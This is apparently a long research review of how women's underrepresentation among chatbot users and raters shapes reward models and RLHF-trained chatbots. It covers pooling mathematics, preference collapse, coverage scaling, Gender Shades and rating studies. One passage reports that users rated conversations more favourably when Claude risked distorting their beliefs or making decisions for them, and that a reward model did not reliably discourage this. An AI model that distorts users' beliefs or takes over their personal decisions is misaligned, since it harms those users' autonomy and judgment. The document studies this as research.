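Women have been much better represented among the people companies pay to judge answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported that 13 of the 21 raters who answered its survey (61.9%) were women. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports that 44.4% of raters were women, 50.0% were men and 5.6% were non-binary or gave another answer. Those percentages would fit a survey of just 18 people, with eight women, nine men and one other person.

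DeepMind's raters for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, were 54% women and 45% men, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). All of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language.

These pools are at least four years old and two of the surveys were tiny, so they are weak evidence about today's raters. But they show that a shortage of women among users need not carry over to ratings, since a company can choose its paid raters even though it can't choose its users. In Meta's experiment, paid annotators' judgements had most of the influence.

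A balanced pool of raters cannot fully make up for an unbalanced set of users. Annotators usually follow the company's written guidelines, so their own tastes affect their ratings less. They also often judge answers to other people's prompts. Meta drew some of its prompts for helpfulness training from real conversations, and King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI have people review users' chats for training. If men wrote most of the prompts, raters would still spend most of their time on men's requests, even if half the raters were women.

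### Does user data still count for much?

Developers now also have ways to train a chatbot that don't require user feedback. They use models to write many of the training examples and to judge answers against written principles. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. The underrepresentation of women among users might therefore matter less than it did in 2023.

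Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often includes examples that models generate from a company's written rules, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". They do not separate users' feedback from paid raters' feedback, so users' feedback alone could play a considerably smaller role.

Their results also suggest that other parts of training can weaken the influence of users' ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or making personal decisions for them. The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, the reward model neither strongly favoured it nor reliably discouraged it.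 If Anthropic's training can weaken a clear preference in the raw ratings, it may also weaken one that comes mainly from men.

Other evidence suggests that AI-written feedback cannot fully replace feedback from users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took user complaints from public chat logs and had models revise each criticized answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when not. Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

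The researchers then took the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen. So an AI judge can miss faults that users complain about. If women stop using a chatbot without complaining, automatic feedback may not reveal what went wrong for them.

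The results for real complaints are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers. The researchers also planted errors in good answers, where the automatic check was much more reliable. Again, the models fixed more errors with feedback than without, 96% versus 86% for Gemini and 78% versus 43% for Qwen. But both experiments tested how models revise an answer, and a model trained on the same complaints may improve less.

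Their method also discarded about half of the complaints as matters of personal preference, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A developer who filtered feedback this way would learn about errors but little about what women or men prefer. If the two groups disagree mainly about tastes, a shortage of complaints from women would do less harm with this filter than without it.

Companies disclose little about how much user data influences today's commercial models. They publish rules about who can opt out and how long they keep chats, but rarely how many chats they train on, how they select them or how much weight they give ratings. King and colleagues conclude that privacy policies often lack essential information. They expected California's Training Data Transparency Act, due to take effect in 2026, to help little because it requires only high-level summaries. OpenAI could use its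 first-name method to estimate women's share of the conversations it trains on and of the ratings it collects, but it has not published either figure.

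## How does a lopsided sample change what a model learns?

If women supply too few of the chats and ratings in a training set, the model can become worse for them in two ways. First, the data may have too few examples of what women ask for, so the model makes more mistakes on their requests. Second, the reward model may merge everyone's ratings into one score, so that answers men like beat answers women like. More data can fix the first problem, but more data in the same proportions won't fix the second.

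### Coverage: fewer examples, more errors

A model usually makes fewer errors on a kind of task as it sees more examples, but each extra example helps less than the one before. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

*a*/*g*ˢ + *b*/*n*ᵗ + *c*,

where *g* is the number of training examples from that group and *n* is the number from everybody. Only the group's own examples reduce *a*/*g*ˢ, anyone's examples reduce *b*/*n*ᵗ, and no amount of data reduces *c*. The exponents *s* and *t* set how quickly more data helps.

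Suppose the model's error rate on women's requests depends only on the number of training examples from women and is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so that *s* is 0.5. In a training set of fixed size, a drop in women's share from 50% to 40% multiplies that error rate by √(50/40), or about 1.12. A drop from 50% to 20% multiplies it by √(50/20), or about 1.58. An error rate of 10% would therefore rise to about 11.2% in the first case and 15.8% in the second.

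An exponent of 0.5 is high. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, they got exponents near 0.5 only for pictures of animals and vehicles. For photographs of skin lesions, grouped by the patient's age, the exponents were 0.13 and 0.20. At 0.20, a drop in a group's share from 50% to 20% raises *a*/*g*ˢ by 20% rather than 58%. The lowest exponent, 0.018, was for women in a census dataset used to predict who earned more than $50,000. At that exponent, the same drop would raise *a*/*g*ˢ by less than 2%. These estimates are rough, as the researchers warn, and none of the datasets involved a chatbot.

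Rolf and colleagues also found that the error averaged over both groups hardly changed across the middle range of shares, even when each group's error changed considerably. A developer who watched only the average could miss these changes.

Under their formula, even a developer who cares only about average error has a reason to want more data from the smaller group. If the two groups' tasks are equally hard to learn, average error is lowest when the smaller group's share of the training data is larger than its share of users. For example, if women account for 40% of a service's use and the exponent is 0.5, the best share of training data from women is about 43%.

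### Gender Shades

The best-known case of unequal error involves faces rather than text. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified the skin types. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people tested but at least 61% of each program's errors.

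Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at two datasets that researchers used to test such programs. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other dataset. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

The programs may have failed on darker-skinned women because their developers trained them on few images of such women, but this is an inference, since the companies did not disclose their training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the early audits did not investigate the causes of the errors. Face++ also had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, so a shortage of darker faces cannot be the whole explanation.

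The companies' response is better evidence. Rolf and colleagues recount that companies collected more data on the groups they had served badly, which often raised overall accuracy too. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Microsoft's gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM's only halved, from 34.4 points to 16.7. The companies may have changed more than their data, but the speed of the improvement suggests that much of the original gap was avoidable.

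A balanced sample doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, however. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study that trained every model on equal numbers of pictures of women and men. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender. The training method also matters. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports much smaller gaps between groups after its researchers made equal performance one of the goals of training.

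### When a group's share makes no difference

Sometimes a model does equally well on a group whether or not its training data include that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether this further training included none of them or only them. But a model that looked for skin disease was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if its further training had included none from that source.

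They propose an explanation based on a model's representations, the long lists of numbers into which it turns each picture or sentence. If two groups' inputs have similar representations whenever the right answer is the same, the model can learn about one group from the other's examples. If the representations differ, the model needs examples from both. The researchers illustrated this with a small model that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. After further training on only red digits, it could still sort green ones, but after further training on only the low or only the high half of the digits, it did badly on the other half.

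They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two groups' representations among inputs with the same right answer. This distance runs from 0, when the groups are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. Changing the groups' shares in the training data can then change the model's accuracy on either group by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

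If ε were 0.02 and overall accuracy stayed the same, changing the mix could move women's accuracy by at most four percentage points. The proof covers models that choose between two labels, and it assumes that the further training changes only the last step, from representation to answer. In experiments that retrained whole models, Alloula and colleagues still found that a group's share of the data mattered more when the groups were further apart.

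In tests of two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender had little effect on accuracy, but balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across groups by about three points.

The same reasoning suggests that a shortage of women's chats might do harm on topics men ask about far less, such as breastfeeding or menopause, because men's other questions would be a poor substitute. A request to shorten an email is probably much the same whoever types it, so men's examples would serve women too. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't include tests of chatbots. Alloula and colleagues leave general-purpose language models to future work, and they warn that companies could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

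### Is 40% of a very large number enough?

The size of chatbot datasets is a strong reason to doubt that poor coverage harms women much. Suppose that a model's error on a subject is 1/√*g*, where *g* is the number of examples from women. With a million examples, losing a fifth of them raises the error from 0.10% to 0.11%. With only 50 examples, losing a fifth raises it from 14% to 16%. The error rises by 12% in both cases, but users could notice only the second increase.

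A service with hundreds of millions of users collects many examples of every common topic, even if women send only 40% of the messages. A model also learns about most rare topics from web text in pre-training, before it sees any chats. So at that share, missing examples probably matter only for rare topics, and perhaps for languages or countries with few female users.

This argument is weaker where women's share is below 40%, and a rough estimate for American users of Claude was 22%. It is also weaker because developers don't train on everything they collect. Meta, for instance, trained its reward model for heart reactions on only a million examples. The effect depends on how many of women's examples remain after the developer's selection.

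### Pooling: one score for everybody

A larger dataset does not help when women and men want different answers to the same request. The reason lies in how developers turn choices into rewards. Typically, a rater sees two answers to one prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers then commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward *r* and sets

*P*(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))),

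where exp is the exponential function. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) turns this into

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)),

where *d* is *r*(A) − *r*(B). Only the difference between the rewards matters. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

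The formula has no term for who the rater is. Given enough choices between A and B, the reward model will learn the difference in scores that reproduces the overall percentage of choices that favored A. Meta's heart model also gave each answer a single score for everyone.

Suppose that men prefer A to B 60% of the time and women prefer A 30% of the time. If women supply a share *w* of the ratings, the pooled preference for A is

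0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.6 − 0.3*w*.

A wins if this exceeds 0.5, which happens only when *w* is below one third. If women and men give equal numbers of ratings, 45% of choices are for A, so B wins. At a women's share of 39%, the figure from the American browsing records, 48.3% are for A and B still wins. At 20%, 54% are for A, so training will push the chatbot towards the answer that most women like less.

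The same sum works for any preferences. Let *m* be the fraction of men who prefer A and *f* the fraction of women. The pooled preference is (1 − *w*)*m* + *wf*, and in a balanced sample it would be 0.5*m* + 0.5*f*. Subtracting one from the other gives the shift that the imbalance causes:

(0.5 − *w*)(*m* − *f*).

In the example, a sample that is 39% women shifts the result by 0.11 × 0.3, or 3.3 percentage points. If women and men agree, *m* − *f* is zero and the imbalance has no effect, however large it is. If they differ by five points, the same sample shifts the result by about half a point.

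An imbalance can change which answer wins only if most men prefer one answer and most women prefer the other. The share of all raters who prefer an answer always lies between the share of men and the share of women who do, so if both are below 50%, the overall share is too, whatever the mix of raters. The effect therefore depends on how often women and men take opposite sides. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but found no significant difference on helpfulness.

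What a model learns about one kind of request depends on women's share of the ratings for that kind, which may be far from their share overall. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models can reflect disagreement, uses the same weighted average but lets the weights vary from question to question. If men leave most of the ratings on programming answers and women leave most of those on advice about friendships, the total could be balanced even though the ratings on each topic are not.

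### How training magnifies a small shift

In the example, a fall in women's share from 50% to 39% changes only about three choices in a hundred. That small shift can still matter because the chatbot learns to give the answer with the higher reward, rather than giving each answer in proportion to how often people chose it.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the chatbot gives A a fraction *x* of the time, its average reward is *x* × *r*(A) + (1 − *x*) × *r*(B), where *r* is the reward for each answer. When *r*(A) is even slightly higher than *r*(B), every increase in *x* raises the average, so the chatbot gets the highest average reward by always giving A and never giving the answer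 that 49% of raters prefer.

Near the tipping point, a small change in the sample can therefore reverse the chatbot's behaviour. With the preferences above, when women make up 34% of the sample, overall preference for A is 49.8% and the chatbot always gives B. Reducing women's share to 33% raises preference for A to 50.1%, so the chatbot always gives A.

Developers usually soften this with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. The strength of the penalty is a number, β. Xiao and colleagues use an earlier result for what the best chatbot then does. For two answers, it comes to

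odds of giving A = (reference model's odds of giving A) × exp(*d*/β),

where *d* is again A's lead in reward. The table applies this formula to the example, assuming that the reference model gave A and B equally often. Xiao and colleagues tried both of these values of β in their own experiments.

| Women's share of ratings | Choices that favour A | How often the chatbot gives A (β = 1) | How often it gives A (β = 0.1) | How often it gives A (no penalty) |
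|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| 39% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 0% |
| 20% | 54% | 54% | 83% | 100% |

With the weaker penalty, β = 0.1, a three-point shift in the ratings becomes a 22-point shift in what the chatbot does, and a nine-point shift becomes a 71-point shift. These results are for perfect training, but developers often stop early, which makes the outcome less extreme.

Setting β to 1, so that the chatbot's answers match the ratings, isn't obviously better for users. If half the users are women and the chatbot always gives B, the answer suits 70% of women and 40% of men, or 55% of users overall. If it gives A 45% of the time at random, the answer suits only 50.5%. Always giving the answer most raters prefer therefore suits more users, provided that the raters resemble the users. When they don't, the chatbot may always give the answer that suits fewer users. In this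 example that is A, which suits 60% of men and 30% of women, or 45% of users.

Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on a different fault, which arises even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. In the formula, the chatbot's odds of giving an answer depend on the reference model as well as on the ratings. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time, then at β = 1 the chatbot still gives A about 99% of the time, even though 55% of a balanced group of raters prefer B. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority's preference has almost no effect on the chatbot's answers. In their tests on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often put nearly all its probability on one of two answers, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is partly because the answers differ in length.

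A developer could collect as many ratings from women as from men and still release a chatbot whose habits come largely from earlier training. The mathematical result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the chatbot can represent any mix of answers, and that training finds the exact optimum.

### What one reward can and cannot represent

With only two possible answers, pooled ratings amount to a majority vote, but most requests to a chatbot have many possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices, such as the rater's gender. They call this missing information hidden context, and they proved that the reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance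 of beating another answer, across all the alternatives.

The Borda count can favour a minority or a majority, depending on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose that all men rank three answers A, B, C and all women rank them B, C, A. If women supply 40% of the ratings, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. B wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If women's share falls to 20%, A averages 80% and B averages 60%, so A wins. The winner changes when women's share is one third, which matches the earlier threshold only by coincidence.

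The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real developers meet none of these conditions exactly. For example, they often compare answers that their own model wrote, so some answers come up much more than others. But assuming unlimited data makes the result more worrying in one respect, because it means that collecting more ratings would not remove the distortion.

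Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons between answers don't record how much people care about the difference. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from richer families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students may then not find out how they could afford college, which is a much greater harm than the small nuisance richer students avoid. The same could happen with a warning that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy. Most men would find it irrelevant, so if men supplied most of the ratings, the chatbot could learn to leave it out.

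The researchers proved that pooling ranks answers by their average value to people if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, so that no answer is unusually divisive. They also proved that no method that uses only which answer people chose can recover the average value in every case, even with unlimited choices. This is partly in pooling's favour, since the alternative of giving more weight to people with strong feelings has its own dangers.

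Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a minimum for how badly a single reward must fit a group. They describe each reward model by a list of numbers, its parameters, and measure the distance between the parameters that fit everyone's pooled preferences and those that fit one group's. That distance is at least

ε(1 − *w*) / 4*D*,

where *w* is the group's share of the ratings and *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers by which the reward model describes an answer. Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0.3 in the example of answers A and B.

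If women's share falls from 50% to 39%, this minimum rises by 22%, and if their share falls from 50% to 20%, it rises by 60%. The minimum is well above zero even at a share of 50%, and it reaches zero only if women supply all the ratings or agree with men. A further theorem extends the result from the reward model to the chatbot. Under this theorem, the chatbot must fall short of the best one for that group, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive or its share falls. Both results assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. With more than two groups, they apply only to the most distinctive group.

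Chakraborty and colleagues then tested how quickly a reward model becomes less accurate for a minority group as that group's share of raters shrinks. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the number of raters from each. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
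|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the simulated minority's share of the data fell from a half to a third, the reward model went from predicting that group's choices fairly well to predicting them slightly worse than chance. Making the minority much smaller reduced accuracy comparatively little further. Women's estimated share of use on several chatbots is also between a third and a half. But the drop in accuracy for women would probably be much smaller, because the researchers gave the simulated groups distinct tastes, and the tastes of real women and men overlap far more.

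A smaller experiment looked at what the chatbot itself writes. The researchers trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, to write film reviews. They made 80% of the preference data favour positive reviews and 20% favour short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A different training method from the same paper satisfied both groups by producing reviews that were positive and short.

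Balancing the sample, by recruiting more women or giving their ratings more weight, would remove the shift caused by having too few of them, but it would not help people whose preferences are also rare among women. Suppose one in five women and no men need a certain kind of answer, and everyone else prefers the usual one. In a balanced sample, 10% of people would prefer the less common answer, compared with about 8% in a sample that is 39% women, so the chatbot would give the usual answer in both cases.

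## Do women and men reward different answers, and does it matter who trains the model?

In the studies so far, women and men ask chatbots for broadly similar things and agree on most of what makes an answer good. The clearest difference is that women judge offensive and stereotyped answers more harshly. In one experiment, models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's.

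### What women and men ask for

The most direct comparison of women's and men's requests is in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks, and asked them to donate their whole ChatGPT history, which produced 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Participants stated their own gender, so nobody had to guess it from names. Men made up 65.9% of the sample, and their share ranged from 44.7% in Brazil to 77.2% in India.

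A language model sorted the conversations into 24 topics that OpenAI uses in its research. The researchers then compared each topic's share of women's and men's conversations in each country, and seven differences looked statistically significant when considered individually. For example, women in India asked for tutoring more often, and men in Brazil asked for more help with programming. Some differences went against stereotype, such as men in Pakistan using ChatGPT more than women did for relationships and personal reflection.

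But 24 topics in four countries make 96 comparisons. Even if women and men asked for the same things, about five comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the seven differences remained significant.

Two differences remained when the researchers sorted the conversations in other ways. In India, coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. In Brazil, when a program grouped conversations by similarity, without OpenAI's categories, programming and technology made up a larger share of men's conversations than women's, by somewhere between 3 and 11 percentage points.

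The study could easily have missed other differences. Only 50 of its participants were Pakistani women. In Pakistan, coursework's share of conversations was 12 points higher for women than for men, a bigger gap than in India, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true gap could have been as large as 26 points or slightly reversed. All the participants did paid online tasks, and many were students. Women and men in this group may make more similar requests than women and men in general, who often do different jobs.

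OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which inferred gender from first names, covered far more people and found differences in the same direction. Users with typically female names were more likely to ask for writing help and practical guidance, while those with typically male names were more likely to ask for technical help, information or images. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages in that study, so even a large gender difference in programming requests would leave most of ChatGPT's traffic unaffected.

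The table shows the reasons American adults gave Pew in February 2026 for using chatbots, as reported by Park. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of men and women or, for work, of employed men and women.

| Purpose | Men | Women | Women's share of people with this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 45% | 39% | 46% |
| Tasks at work (employed adults) | 40% | 35% | 47% |
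| Fun or entertainment | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Making or editing images or videos | 24% | 23% | 49% |
| Medical advice | 21% | 19% | 48% |
| Diet or fitness information | 20% | 19% | 49% |
| News | 15% | 12% | 44% |
| Emotional support or advice | 8% | 11% | 58% |
| Companionship | 4% | 4% | 50% |

Women make up at least 44% of the people in every row, so at this level of detail, a developer would not lack examples from women for any purpose. But the survey counts people rather than messages, and its categories are too broad to show differences within a purpose.

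Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied topics in a more varied group of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics. People's backgrounds had some statistically significant links to what they asked about, but every topic included prompts from a mixture of people. The instructions also influenced the topics, since participants had to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects.

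### How women and men rate the same answers

Ali and colleagues found the gender difference in toxicity ratings mentioned in the previous section by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers between September 2024 and January 2025. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The sample included 549 women and 510 men.

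The researchers chose material that people were likely to disagree about. They took prompts that mentioned gender from collections designed to expose bias or provoke harmful answers. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes instructed to reply as a believer in patriarchy and sometimes as an empathetic person. One prompt asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, and the model's answer treated the premise as true and gave reasons for it.

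Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. These percentages are differences in odds, calculated after the researchers grouped the ratings into agree, neutral and disagree. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Under the pooling formula, a moderate shortage of women would barely change the overall result when the gap is this small.

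The toxicity result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but its size is uncertain. The p-value implies that men's odds were between roughly 7% and 28% lower.

Women and men did not differ significantly in how they rated helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness. For helpfulness, the results are consistent with men's odds of giving a favourable rating being anywhere from 7% lower to 24% higher than women's, so a moderate difference is still possible. Helpfulness is probably the quality that matters most for ordinary use.

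Other characteristics mattered about as much as gender, or more, but for different qualities. Women had 22% higher odds than men of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating and 26% higher odds of giving it a higher stereotyping rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Helpfulness ratings differed most by age, with people in their fifties rating answers as much less helpful than people under 31 did.

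### Ratings of more ordinary conversations

The PRISM conversations are a better guide to everyday preferences, although many concerned values or controversies. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used these ratings to test whether particular qualities in an answer raised or lowered the scores men gave more than the scores everyone else gave. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit estimated how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect, careful reasoning or toxicity.

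No gender difference met the study's standard of evidence, a probability of about 99% that the difference ran in a given direction. The closest was for reasoning and nuance, with a probability of about 97% that men rewarded them more than women did. Even if that difference is real, it was only about a ninth as large as the general preference for well-reasoned answers, which women shared. A developer who trained on too many men's ratings would then get a model that reasoned slightly more than women wanted.

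The researchers ran the same test for age, ethnicity and whether people thought AI should reflect their values. They found differences that met their standard for all three, but not for gender. For example, people under 45 gave lower scores than older people to toxic answers and to answers that told personal stories.

PRISM does not contradict the finding that women object more to toxic answers. Its estimate of the gender difference for toxicity was close to zero, but so uncertain that the true difference could be more than half as large as toxicity's overall effect on scores. Many of PRISM's models also had safeguards, whereas Ali and colleagues deliberately used a model without them. The gender difference may appear mainly when people see openly offensive material.

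DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, could help show whether women and men judge answers differently. According to *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, 173 American and Indian raters, balanced by gender, judged 990 conversations for one part of DICES. Each question got 72 responses on average, enough to compare women and men on a single conversation, whereas each answer in the study by Ali and colleagues had only about three raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that, out of 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". These totals combine women and men, so they don't show whether the two groups disagreed.

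### Friendly and direct chatbots

Women and men might also prefer different tones, and training on users' heart reactions can change a chatbot's tone. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 Americans, half of them women, to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a friendly version or a direct one. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave the same route, but the friendly version added encouragement and occasional remarks about the surroundings.

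With the friendly chatbot's help, 76% of people found the embassy, compared with 62% for the direct version. Its users also rated their satisfaction about six points higher, on a scale from 19 to 133. Another 158 people, who got plain written instructions instead of a chatbot, did best at the task.

The friendly tone appeared to help women more than men. It multiplied women's odds of success by about 2.9 and men's by about 1.35, and it raised women's satisfaction by 6.8 points and men's by 3.9. The effect was statistically significant only among women, but this does not show that only women benefit, because the difference between the two effects was not itself significant for success (p = 0.14) or satisfaction (p = 0.43).

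A study of this size could easily miss a real gap. Estimating how much an effect differs between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as estimating the effect itself with the same precision. The results for success are consistent with men benefiting much less than women, or slightly more. Derner and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

How often people used chatbots predicted their satisfaction better than gender did. Each step up a seven-point scale of use was associated with about 2.6 more points of satisfaction, so the most frequent users would score about 15 points higher than the least frequent. Gender had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for frequency of use and the chatbot's tone. Developers may therefore get too little feedback from dissatisfied people of either sex, who use chatbots less.

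### Training on women's ratings or on men's

None of these comparisons shows whether differences between raters survive training. Ali and colleagues tested this directly by training one copy of a model on toxicity ratings from women and another on an equal number from men. They repeated this on seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to produce the better-rated answer and less likely to produce the worse-rated one, without a separate reward model. The trained models then wrote new answers, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. To check these scores, two human experts judged 50 answers and agreed with the scores about 85% of the time.

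Across the seven models, the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The researchers report this in their introduction as an advantage of about 3.4 percentage points. The p-value was again 0.002, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.013 to 0.057. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change how emotionally aware the models were.

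It also had little effect on general knowledge. On a test of 1,000 questions in subjects such as science and history, the copies trained on women's ratings did better for five of the seven models and worse for two. Every difference was under two percentage points, so chance could account for all of them.

Ali and colleagues also compared models trained on ratings of emotional awareness from different political and ethnic groups. The share of answers showing emotional awareness was about 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives' ratings. It was about 4.6 points higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants' ratings.

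In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated the answers more toxic than men did, while liberals and white participants rated them less emotionally aware than conservatives and Black participants did. This suggests that the groups mostly wanted the same thing but set different standards for it. If so, a developer with too few women raters might get part of the same benefit by giving all its raters stricter guidelines.

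Technical choices changed the models more than the raters' gender did. The table compares their effects on toxicity, using the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Choice that reduced toxicity | Alternative | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings | Yes-or-no ratings | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO | GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 |
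| Keeping every rating | Using only unanimous ratings | 0.203 |

The figure for GRPO comes from models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware.

Keeping every rating may work better partly because it leaves more data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so a training set of unanimous ratings was very small. But the amount of data cannot explain the whole advantage, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all, even though it left only one label for each answer, as majority voting did.

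How a developer combines conflicting ratings also affects how much influence women have. If two men disagree with one woman about an answer, a majority vote discards her rating, while an average still reflects it. A developer could therefore reduce women's influence more by combining ratings badly than by collecting slightly too few from women.

### What a realistic imbalance would do

The training experiment compared ratings entirely from women with ratings entirely from men, but no large developer has data that one-sided. Ali and colleagues did not train models on mixtures. If the effect were proportional to women's share, a fall from 50% to 40% would raise toxicity by 0.0035, a tenth of the full 0.035 effect. A fall to 22%, the rough estimate for American use of Claude, would raise it by about 0.01. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 from where the models started.

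The effect may not be proportional, though, because training can magnify small shifts when votes between answers are close. A ten-point fall in women's share might leave the answers to most requests unchanged but greatly change the answers to a few.

The gender of raters would probably matter less for a commercial chatbot than it did in the experiment. The seven models tested were small, and their makers had removed or left out safety training. A chatbot that rarely insults anyone has less room to become less toxic. The experiment also focused on hostile questions about gender, a subject on which women and men are especially likely to disagree, so it offers little evidence about who should rate a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

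The result is somewhat uncertain even for these models. Participants rated answers drawn at random, so the women's and men's sets did not contain exactly the same answers. All seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings. If the women's set happened to contain more useful examples, all seven would have benefited, and the p-value would not reflect this. Repeating the study with new raters would be a better check than adding more models.

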